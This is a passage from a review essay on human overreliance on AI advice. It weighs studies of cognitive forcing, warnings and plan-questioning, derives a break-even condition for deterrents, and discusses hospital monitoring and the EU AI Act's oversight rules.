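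Users may also start answering the questions mechanically, as some doctors may have done with O'Sullivan and Schofield's SLOW checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on the user's answers. They add that a user and a language model might adapt to each other over time and settle into superficial exchanges. They recommend reflection machines only where people have at least a little time to think, which rules out decisions made in seconds.

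Defeaters, an idea from a framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, challenge a recommendation more directly. There are two kinds. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the basis for a recommendation, for instance by warning that a scan is too blurred to be reliable. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different answer, such as laboratory results that fit diagnosis B better than the recommended diagnosis A. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because they show the user the contrary evidence.

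This should help most with weak automation bias, where the user has not looked at the evidence. The radiologist who has already noticed the spiky edges learns nothing new from a reminder about them, but the reminder might still sway her because the objection now comes from the system she trusts.

The system also has to detect when an objection is warranted. If it can detect that the laboratory results contradict its diagnosis, engineers could often have it change the diagnosis instead. Defeaters make more sense when the contrary evidence comes from a source that the diagnostic model does not use, such as a separate set of clinical rules. False objections could lead a doctor to reject correct advice. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that too many defeaters could overload users or lead them to ignore defeaters, but do not say how many would be too many. They argue for both tools on philosophical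 grounds and do not test either in an experiment.

### Six designs for diabetes decisions

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared several of these ideas in an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants, in six groups of 18, each answered 20 questions three times: alone, then with an AI's answer, then with the AI's answer and one kind of support, which differed by group. The table gives the p-value for the change in each group's engagement and accuracy.

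| Support | What participants saw or did | Engagement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | Read the AI's reasons | 0.049 | unclear |
| Visual explanation | Saw what the AI had focused on | 0.776 | unclear |
| Confidence levels | Saw the AI's confidence and their own | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Human feedback | Entered their own confidence | 0.006 | 0.674 |
| AI-driven questions | Answered questions about the AI's suggestion | 0.058 | 0.302 |
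| Performance chart | Saw their own and the AI's results over time | 0.009 | 0.092 |

The accuracy results for the two kinds of explanation are unclear because the paper is inconsistent. One passage reports a significant improvement from visual explanations, but a later one reports no significant improvement from them. The abstract lists text explanations among the designs that significantly improved accuracy. It also lists the performance chart, although the chart's p-value was 0.092.

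Confidence levels are the only design with a clear gain in accuracy, and the only one with a p-value below about 0.008, a cautious threshold when testing six groups. However, participants were answering each question for the third time, so some may have improved just by reconsidering. Comparing the groups with one another would address this, but with 18 people per group, it could detect only large differences.

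More engagement did not reliably improve accuracy. People who entered their own confidence became more engaged but no more accurate. In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger note that there is no simple way to measure engagement and propose developing a questionnaire.

The experiment provides better evidence of overreliance than of how to reduce it. Participants who had been right abandoned their answer in 94 of the 203 cases (46%) where the AI was wrong. Participants who had been wrong corrected their answer in 200 of the 481 cases (42%) where the AI was right. They were about as ready to give up a right answer as a wrong one. The share of right answers rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 78% of the time. These figures combine all six groups, so they can't show whether any of the designs made people better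 at rejecting wrong advice.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Language models now often write a plan before carrying out a longer task, which gives the user a chance to catch a misunderstanding early. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help users do this. In their study, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. The researchers had planted errors in three of the plans. One had a wrong step, one was missing a step and one had irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, so those three drafts contained the same errors.

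After first looking at the plan and draft, 60 people continued with no exercise. Another 45 chose at least one step of the plan and identified an assumption the AI had made in it, either from a list or in their own words. A third group of 50 picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. The remaining 59 did both exercises. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted a flawed plan or draft.

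Overreliance was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who answered the what-if questions. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons), but neither group differed detectably from people who got no questions. According to the abstract, the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this test shows only that overreliance was lower with that exercise than with the what-if questions. The assumptions exercise may have reduced overreliance, or the what-if questions may have increased it, perhaps by distracting people from the error.

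An analysis in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, adds to the uncertainty. In it, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for people without questions, whereas in the unadjusted results the assumptions group had the highest. People also did better on the tasks with planted errors in the appendix analysis, but worse on them in the main results. Both reversals would make sense if right and wrong judgements were swapped in the appendix analysis. In that case, the adjusted results would support the assumptions exercise, even compared with asking no questions. But this is a guess, and the data would need rechecking before anyone relied on it.

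The two exercises also differed in how their questions were written. GPT-4o wrote the assumption questions separately for each step, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. A specific question about a faulty step may have pointed people towards the error, much as a defeater would. If so, the content of the questions mattered more than whether they asked about assumptions or consequences.

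The questions seem to have had few drawbacks. Reported workload did not differ detectably between the four groups, and neither did the rate at which people wrongly rejected sound work. People rated the two exercises together as the most helpful for giving feedback, although the combination did not detectably reduce overreliance. In separate interviews, half of the 12 participants preferred the assumptions exercise. One person said the what-if questions had interrupted their thinking.

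Welzel and Vincent also tried to make writers reflect, using an interface that measures how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion and shows them the result as they write. In a trial with four students, it seemed to make them more aware of what they were borrowing. The trial was too small to show whether the display changes what people accept, and borrowing from a good suggestion is not a mistake.

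### Warnings

A warning is the simplest of these designs because it needs no information about the case at hand. Vicente and Matute tested three warnings in the 2026 paper, using the two-phase tissue task from their earlier work on bias transfer. As before, the AI was wrong about ten of the 60 samples in the first phase, all ten of the same kind, and was switched off for the second phase.

The first experiment divided 175 university students into three groups. Before starting, one group learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another learned that 80% were correct, and the third learned nothing about its accuracy. In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI can reduce human error, and half of them also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the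 warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often each group misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" (64 people) | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" (52) | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing (59) | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned (100) | 17% | 14% |
| 2: not warned (98) | 30% | 28% |
| 3: warned, with AI in first phase (81) | 32% | 15% |
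| 3: not warned, with AI in first phase (84) | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warned, no AI at any point (78) | 4% | 6% |

According to the abstract, emphasising the AI's errors reduced people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions and acquire the AI's bias more than emphasising its accuracy did. The first experiment supports only part of this. People who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those given no information about accuracy, but only in the second half of the phase with AI. The groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly at any point, so the experiment doesn't establish that one wording works better than the other. Kim and Song, whom Vicente and Matute cite, found that people who read either wording were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than people given no information.

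The evidence is stronger in the second experiment, where the warning probably did reduce bias transfer. Warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones across both phases combined (p = 0.005), and the gap was about as large without the AI as with it. The paper reports no separate test for the phase without AI, but a rough calculation from its published averages gives a p-value of about 0.002.

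In the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made the AI's error in 32% of cases, eight times as often as people who had no AI. After the AI was turned off, warned and unwarned participants still did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning reduced bias transfer, because unwarned participants made significantly more errors than the group without AI and warned participants did not. But this pattern does not show that the warning made a difference. The comparison between warned participants and the group without AI also missed significance largely because of a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Without it, the p-value would be about 0.04, which suggests that some of the AI's bias remained despite the warning.

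Together, the experiments support the abstract's general claim better than most of their individual tests do. In the phase without AI, people who read about errors did better than those who didn't by 12, 14 and 9 percentage points. The weighted average is about 12 points, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference that large and consistent. But in the first two experiments, the warnings did not detectably stop the bias from spreading to new, ambiguous samples.

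It is less clear how the warnings worked. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong suggestions most often, even though their estimate of its error rate (22%) was closer to the true figure (17%) than either of the other groups' estimates. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not stop them from accepting its errors. A warning may instead make people look more carefully from the start, before following the AI becomes a habit.

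Other warnings have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people kept following wrong advice even after learning about the AI's limitations. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study had also read a warning, and 20 hours of training did not prevent physicians from accepting planted errors. A warning can prompt people to check the advice, but it doesn't give them the knowledge or means to do so. People in the tissue task needed neither, because the correct answer was visible in every sample.

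The warning might also have led participants to reject good advice if the task had been hard enough that they needed the AI. Warned participants made no more errors than others on the samples that the AI classified correctly, but the task was so simple that almost everyone could classify those without help. Vicente and Matute mention research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair.

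### How the designs compare

The designs can be compared by how they affect the wrong advice people accept, the right advice they reject and the time they spend.

| Design | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | less if it makes errors easy to check, otherwise the same or more | often less | saves work if it simplifies checking, otherwise adds reading |
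| Confidence score | unclear, though accuracy rose in one small study | unclear | very little |
| Partial explanation | less than with none, more than with a full one | unclear | leaves more work to the user than a full one |
| Evidence only | no recommendation to accept | none to reject, but the user loses good advice | about 20 seconds more per word puzzle |
| Reflection machine or defeater | untested | untested | needs time to think or to weigh more evidence |
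| Questions about assumptions | less than with what-if questions, but not detectably less than with none | no detectable change | no detectable change in reported workload |
| General warning | 17% instead of 30% in one experiment, 32% instead of 35% in another | no detectable change on easy cases | one short message at the start |

Explanations that make an error easy to see have the best evidence for reducing overreliance. They are also the hardest to build for expert work, because practitioners can rarely check the AI's reasons as conclusively as they could check a route through a maze. Warnings can be added to any system and cost almost nothing, so they are worth trying even though their effect varies.

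A warning's effect on how people use correct advice matters most when the AI is usually right. In the second warning experiment, each person saw ten wrong recommendations and 50 correct ones. The warning prevented slightly more than one mistake per person on the ten wrong ones. If it had also caused each person to make two more mistakes on the 50 correct ones, they would have made fewer mistakes overall without it.

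## When deterring reliance is worth its cost

Preventing one mistake at the price of two others is a good trade if the one is a missed cancer and the two are needless follow-up appointments. A hospital that is considering a deterrent therefore has to weigh errors as well as count them. The argument for deterrent design rests on four claims:

1. Wrong recommendations do serious harm.
2. People don't catch enough of them unprompted.
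3. Deterrents lead people to accept fewer of them.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the cost in rejected good advice and lost time.

### Objections to the argument

Evidence of harm outside experiments is thin. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the known incidents are often isolated. In one, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Ibrahim and colleagues also had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and counted a report as overreliance only if all three agreed. The number of such reports rose as AI spread. But the database leaves out the times people relied on AI without trouble, so it can't show how often reliance does harm.

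Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the evidence is missing partly because researchers lack good ways to measure overreliance on language models in everyday use. They add that waiting for proof would be a mistake when harms such as lost skill develop slowly. This is a good reason to start measuring overreliance, but a weaker reason to slow down every decision, because a deterrent can also make people reject good advice.

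People also catch some AI errors without a deterrent. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants advised by a failing AI were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working unaided.

It is less certain whether deterrents work. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but it did not help in the experiments on heart sounds or psychiatric decisions. These experiments were short, and a prompt that makes someone think on the first day may no longer do so after a year. Even if a deterrent keeps working, its drawbacks can outweigh its benefits.

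### A break-even condition

Five quantities determine whether a deterrent is worthwhile:

- *p* is the share of recommendations that are right.
- *g* is how much the deterrent raises people's accuracy when the AI is wrong.
- *l* is how much it lowers their accuracy when the AI is right.
- *k* is how many times worse it is to miss an AI error than to lose a right answer the AI would have supplied.
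- *t* is the cost of the extra time per case, in the same units as a lost right answer.

The deterrent pays when

*k* × *g* × (1 − *p*) > *l* × *p* + *t*

The left side is the harm it prevents in an average case, and the right side is the harm it causes plus the cost of time.

The meal experiment provides rough values for *g* and *l*. Compared with immediate explanations, forcing made people 19 percentage points more likely to pick the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, so *g* is 0.19. The overall averages imply a loss of about 5 points when it was right, so *l* is about 0.05. If both kinds of error are equally bad and time costs nothing, the two sides are equal when

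*p* = *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*) = 0.19 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.79

Forcing would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time, just below this limit. Above the limit, forcing is worthwhile only if missing an AI error is worse than losing a right answer. The table shows how many times worse a missed error must be, still ignoring time. The last column uses the experiment's stricter measure, which also required participants to choose the best replacement for the ingredient.

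| AI accuracy | *k* needed, right ingredient | *k* needed, whole decision |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 7 |
| 95% | 5 | 15 |
| 99% | 26 | 77 |

In 1,000 cases with an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would prevent about 10 errors on the 50 wrong recommendations but cause about 48 errors on the 950 right ones.

A *k* of 5 may be realistic in cancer screening, where most correct recommendations are "benign" and rejecting one usually leads to a needless recall. But a radiologist who rejects a correct warning misses a cancer too. So *k* depends on how bad a missed cancer is, which errors the AI makes, and which correct advice people reject.

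Time can matter as much as accuracy. One of the forcing designs made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer. Over the same 1,000 cases, these waits would add more than eight hours, or about 53 minutes for each error prevented.

These figures illustrate the method and should not be used to decide what a clinic does. Buçinca and colleagues did not make this calculation, and the difference in overall accuracy used to derive *l* could easily be due to chance. If the true difference were up to two percentage points higher or lower, the *k* needed at 95% accuracy could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. People's behaviour also changes with the AI's accuracy. If they rarely see an error, they may check less carefully even with a deterrent, which would lower *g*, or accept more of the good advice, which would lower *l*.

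The break-even point also differs between groups of participants. Forcing breaks even at an AI accuracy of about 83% for those with a high need for cognition, compared with 71% for the others. At 95% accuracy, it would need a *k* of about 4 to break even for the first group and about 8 for the second. This gap could be due to chance, but it is consistent with Buçinca and colleagues' concern about inequality. People with a high need for cognition were already better at the task, finding the right ingredient 67% of the time with the AI's help, compared with 44% for the others. If the same is true of doctors, a deterrent may benefit patients least when their doctors most need help.

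### What practitioners think of the friction

A deterrent achieves little if practitioners find ways around it. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) studied eye doctors at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark. In Denmark, 383 ophthalmologists looked after nearly 700,000 patients in 2018. The hospital uses an AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. The AI outlines two early signs of the disease and labels each image green, yellow or red, depending on how many it finds.

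The researchers interviewed seven ophthalmologists and watched three of them work. When all of a patient's images were green, the doctors typically spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. With ten images per patient, this saves about a minute and 40 seconds. It is also risky because the AI checks only for those two signs. One doctor recalled a green image that contained a large tumour.

The researchers then showed six ophthalmologists a prototype with three deterrents. It hid the AI's output until the doctor had entered an assessment, and asked for a written justification if the doctor had found an abnormality. If the AI had found something and the doctor had not, the prototype showed the doctor what the AI had marked.

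Three of the six doctors thought the deterrents would improve their diagnoses but slow them down. The other three thought their diagnoses could hardly get more accurate. Most felt that the AI would be fact-checking them. Some welcomed this, but one who distrusted the system compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive. Written justifications were especially unpopular because they took time and repeated what doctors already wrote in the patient's record.

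Interviews about a prototype can't show whether it would improve diagnoses, and doctors may be poor judges of how much they could improve. Their concern about time is easier to accept. Hiding the labels would remove a shortcut that some of them use to get through the images, and the hospital introduced the AI partly to save time. In other settings, answering before seeing the AI's output may add little time. Bach and colleagues note that the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study took about as long whether they saw the AI's output first or last.

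Employers face the same pressure. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that workplaces that measure output by speed or volume leave little room for reflection. An organisation has a reason to buy a rival product if it offers the same advice without the friction.

Practitioners who accept a deterrent may still get used to it. De Jong warns that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking, much as they dismiss security warnings. Bach and colleagues recommend switching deterrents on only occasionally, which might slow this down and would make doctors feel less constantly checked. One of the ophthalmologists liked the idea of a periodic reminder to think for himself.

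Using a deterrent in a random tenth of cases divides its benefits and drawbacks by ten, so this alone doesn't change whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It helps only if the deterrent works better when it is rare, or if people also check more carefully in the other nine tenths. Bach and colleagues cite studies in which measures against cognitive bias had positive effects for up to eight weeks, but evidence about longer periods is scarce.

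### Friction as practice

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation also gives a practitioner practice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help preserve diagnostic skill, even though it didn't improve decisions in their experiment. This benefit does not depend on the AI being wrong in the case at hand, so it doesn't shrink as the AI improves. If each case is worth *v* as practice, the condition becomes

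*k* × *g* × (1 − *p*) + *v* > *l* × *p* + *t*

Nobody knows how large *v* is. The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills comes mainly from one observational study of colonoscopy, and according to de Jong, it is unclear whether prompts to reflect sustain expertise over time. The prompts could even erode it, because someone who reflects only when prompted may lose the habit of doing so unprompted, and would then be worse off if the software changed.

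The value of practice also depends on the skill. Ibrahim and colleagues compare language models with calculators, which have probably made people slower at mental arithmetic. This matters little because calculators are very reliable, the lost skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. A radiologist's ability to read a scan is broader, and she needs it to judge the AI or to work when the system is down.

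Trainees probably have the most to gain. All six ophthalmologists thought that the deterrents could help inexperienced colleagues learn, including those who saw little use for them in their own work. An expert may find it tedious to wait for advice she can already evaluate. Software could adjust the deterrents to each professional, but de Jong objects that it would then have to assess their competence, which would give them less control over their own development.

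A hospital that mainly wants to preserve skill could have doctors read a sample of cases alone and show them the AI's answer afterwards. This would take less time than slowing down every decision, and patients would still benefit from the AI's advice.

### More accurate AI

Developers can try to make the AI produce fewer errors instead of deterring people from accepting them. In the meal experiment, people with immediate explanations chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the AI was right and 8% when it was wrong. At those rates, making the AI 5 percentage points more accurate would raise people's accuracy by about 3 points without any extra effort from them. Forcing raised it by 1 point at most, a difference that could be due to chance.

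Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better AI makes measuring overreliance more important, because the remaining errors are more convincing and harder to detect. They may be right about measurement, but better AI weakens the case for using deterrents in every decision. If errors are rarer, a deterrent has fewer to prevent. If they are also harder to spot, it will prevent a smaller share of them and still take just as much of people's time. The case grows stronger only if the remaining errors are much more harmful than the earlier ones.

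### Deterrents for doubtful cases

A more promising approach is to interrupt people only when the AI is likely to be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues propose deciding when to interrupt based on the AI's uncertainty about a case and the user's need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking).

Suppose an AI is right in 95% of 80 cases and 60% of another 20, and can distinguish the two groups. With the values of *g* and *l* from the meal experiment, forcing in all 100 cases would prevent 2.3 errors and cause 4.4. Forcing in only the 20 doubtful cases would prevent 1.5 errors and cause 0.6, so it would be worthwhile even if both kinds of error were equally bad, and it would take a fifth of the time.

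This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. An AI can miss something without being uncertain, as the screening system did when it labelled an image with a tumour green. People may also assume that a case without a prompt is safe. The ophthalmologists read green images faster, which suggests how this could happen, although their system used coloured labels instead of prompts.

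Forcing people to think for themselves may also work least well in the doubtful cases. De Jong reports that in earlier experiments with partial explanations, people engaged with the task when they felt able to reason it out and relied on the AI otherwise. If a case is hard for both the AI and the practitioner, a colleague's second opinion may help more than a prompt to think again.

### Monitoring by the organisation

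A hospital can detect some failures that no single doctor could. Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 5% to 15%. A doctor who reads 20 cases a day would see an average of three errors a day instead of one. But she would see three or more on about one day in 13 even while the AI was working normally, so she could infer little from one such day. A hospital that pooled 200 cases a day would see the daily count rise from about 10 to 30, and a count of 30 would almost never occur by chance if the AI were working normally.

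This assumes that the hospital soon learns which recommendations were wrong. With cancer, that may take months or years. Schlicker and colleagues suggest watching for signs that can be checked without knowing the right answer, such as a change in how often the AI reports a disease or in its results for particular groups of patients. For example, a sudden drop in reported heart murmurs could mean that the AI has stopped detecting them.

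Monitoring can't replace checks on individual cases. It detects a problem only after some patients have received wrong recommendations, and it may miss an error that was there from the start, because such an error causes no change in the results. Comparing hospitals may not reveal the error either if they all use the same system, a risk that Ibrahim and colleagues raise. But monitoring doesn't slow doctors down, and it becomes more useful as AI improves, because individual doctors then see too few errors to notice a pattern.

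### Leaving some decisions to the AI

If people make an AI's decisions worse, an organisation could let the AI decide alone. In the meal experiment, the AI alone would have identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, about 18 percentage points more than people using either kind of interface. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and the people using it were right 81% of the time.

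The human check is most valuable when the AI fails. Suppose the heart-sound AI always either worked as it did in the first block or got every case wrong, as it did in the last. People still got 58% right in that last block. The AI alone would be more accurate on average than people using it, as long as it was failing in fewer than about 13% of cases. But every patient seen during a failure would get the wrong result until somebody noticed. Removing the doctor therefore makes sense only if the organisation can detect failures quickly by other means.

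Doctors also look for problems outside the AI's task. If the Aalborg hospital let its AI clear every patient whose images were green, nobody would check those patients for tumours and other diseases that the system does not cover. Full automation is easier to justify for narrow decisions where the AI covers everything that matters, its accuracy is well established and mistakes are reversible.

The law also limits automation. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits fully automated decisions that use personal data unless a contract requires them, the law authorises them with safeguards, or the person consents. The prohibition can apply even when a human is involved. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that the test is whether the final decision depended decisively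 on the automated one. A bank employee who always follows the score might therefore not count as a human decision-maker.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions overreliance in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and many systems used in areas such as education and credit scoring. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the AI's output. The system must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output ("automation bias").

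The article requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use, but does not prescribe cognitive forcing or any other particular deterrent. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

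None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI medical devices belong to the second group, so the rules may not cover the AI that hospital radiologists use until August 2028.

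Laux and Ruschemeier consider the duty weak even as written. It requires developers to make people aware of automation bias, not to reduce it, and they see a considerable risk that developers will treat displaying a notice as enough. General warnings had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the Act demands effective oversight, developers should have to take measures that work.

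Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act places this duty on the developer, although overreliance happens in the workplace. The developer controls the interface and the instructions, but the employer decides how many cases a doctor must read in an hour. The Act requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias there. Laux and Ruschemeier think employers should share the duty as far as they control the causes.

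Enforcement will be difficult because a single wrong decision rarely proves that someone over-relied on an AI. The person might have made the same mistake alone, and some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers knew about the bias or check time stamps for signs of rushing.

The rule could also lead developers who want to show compliance to encourage users to doubt everything, since the Act names automation bias but not the opposite tendency to reject good advice. The resulting harm would fall less on the developers than on employers and the people affected by the decisions, such as a patient whose doctor dismissed a correct diagnosis.

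Technical standards may eventually determine what developers have to do, because a system that meets the official standards will count as complying with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management. A draft standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents lists a section on automation bias and human factors.
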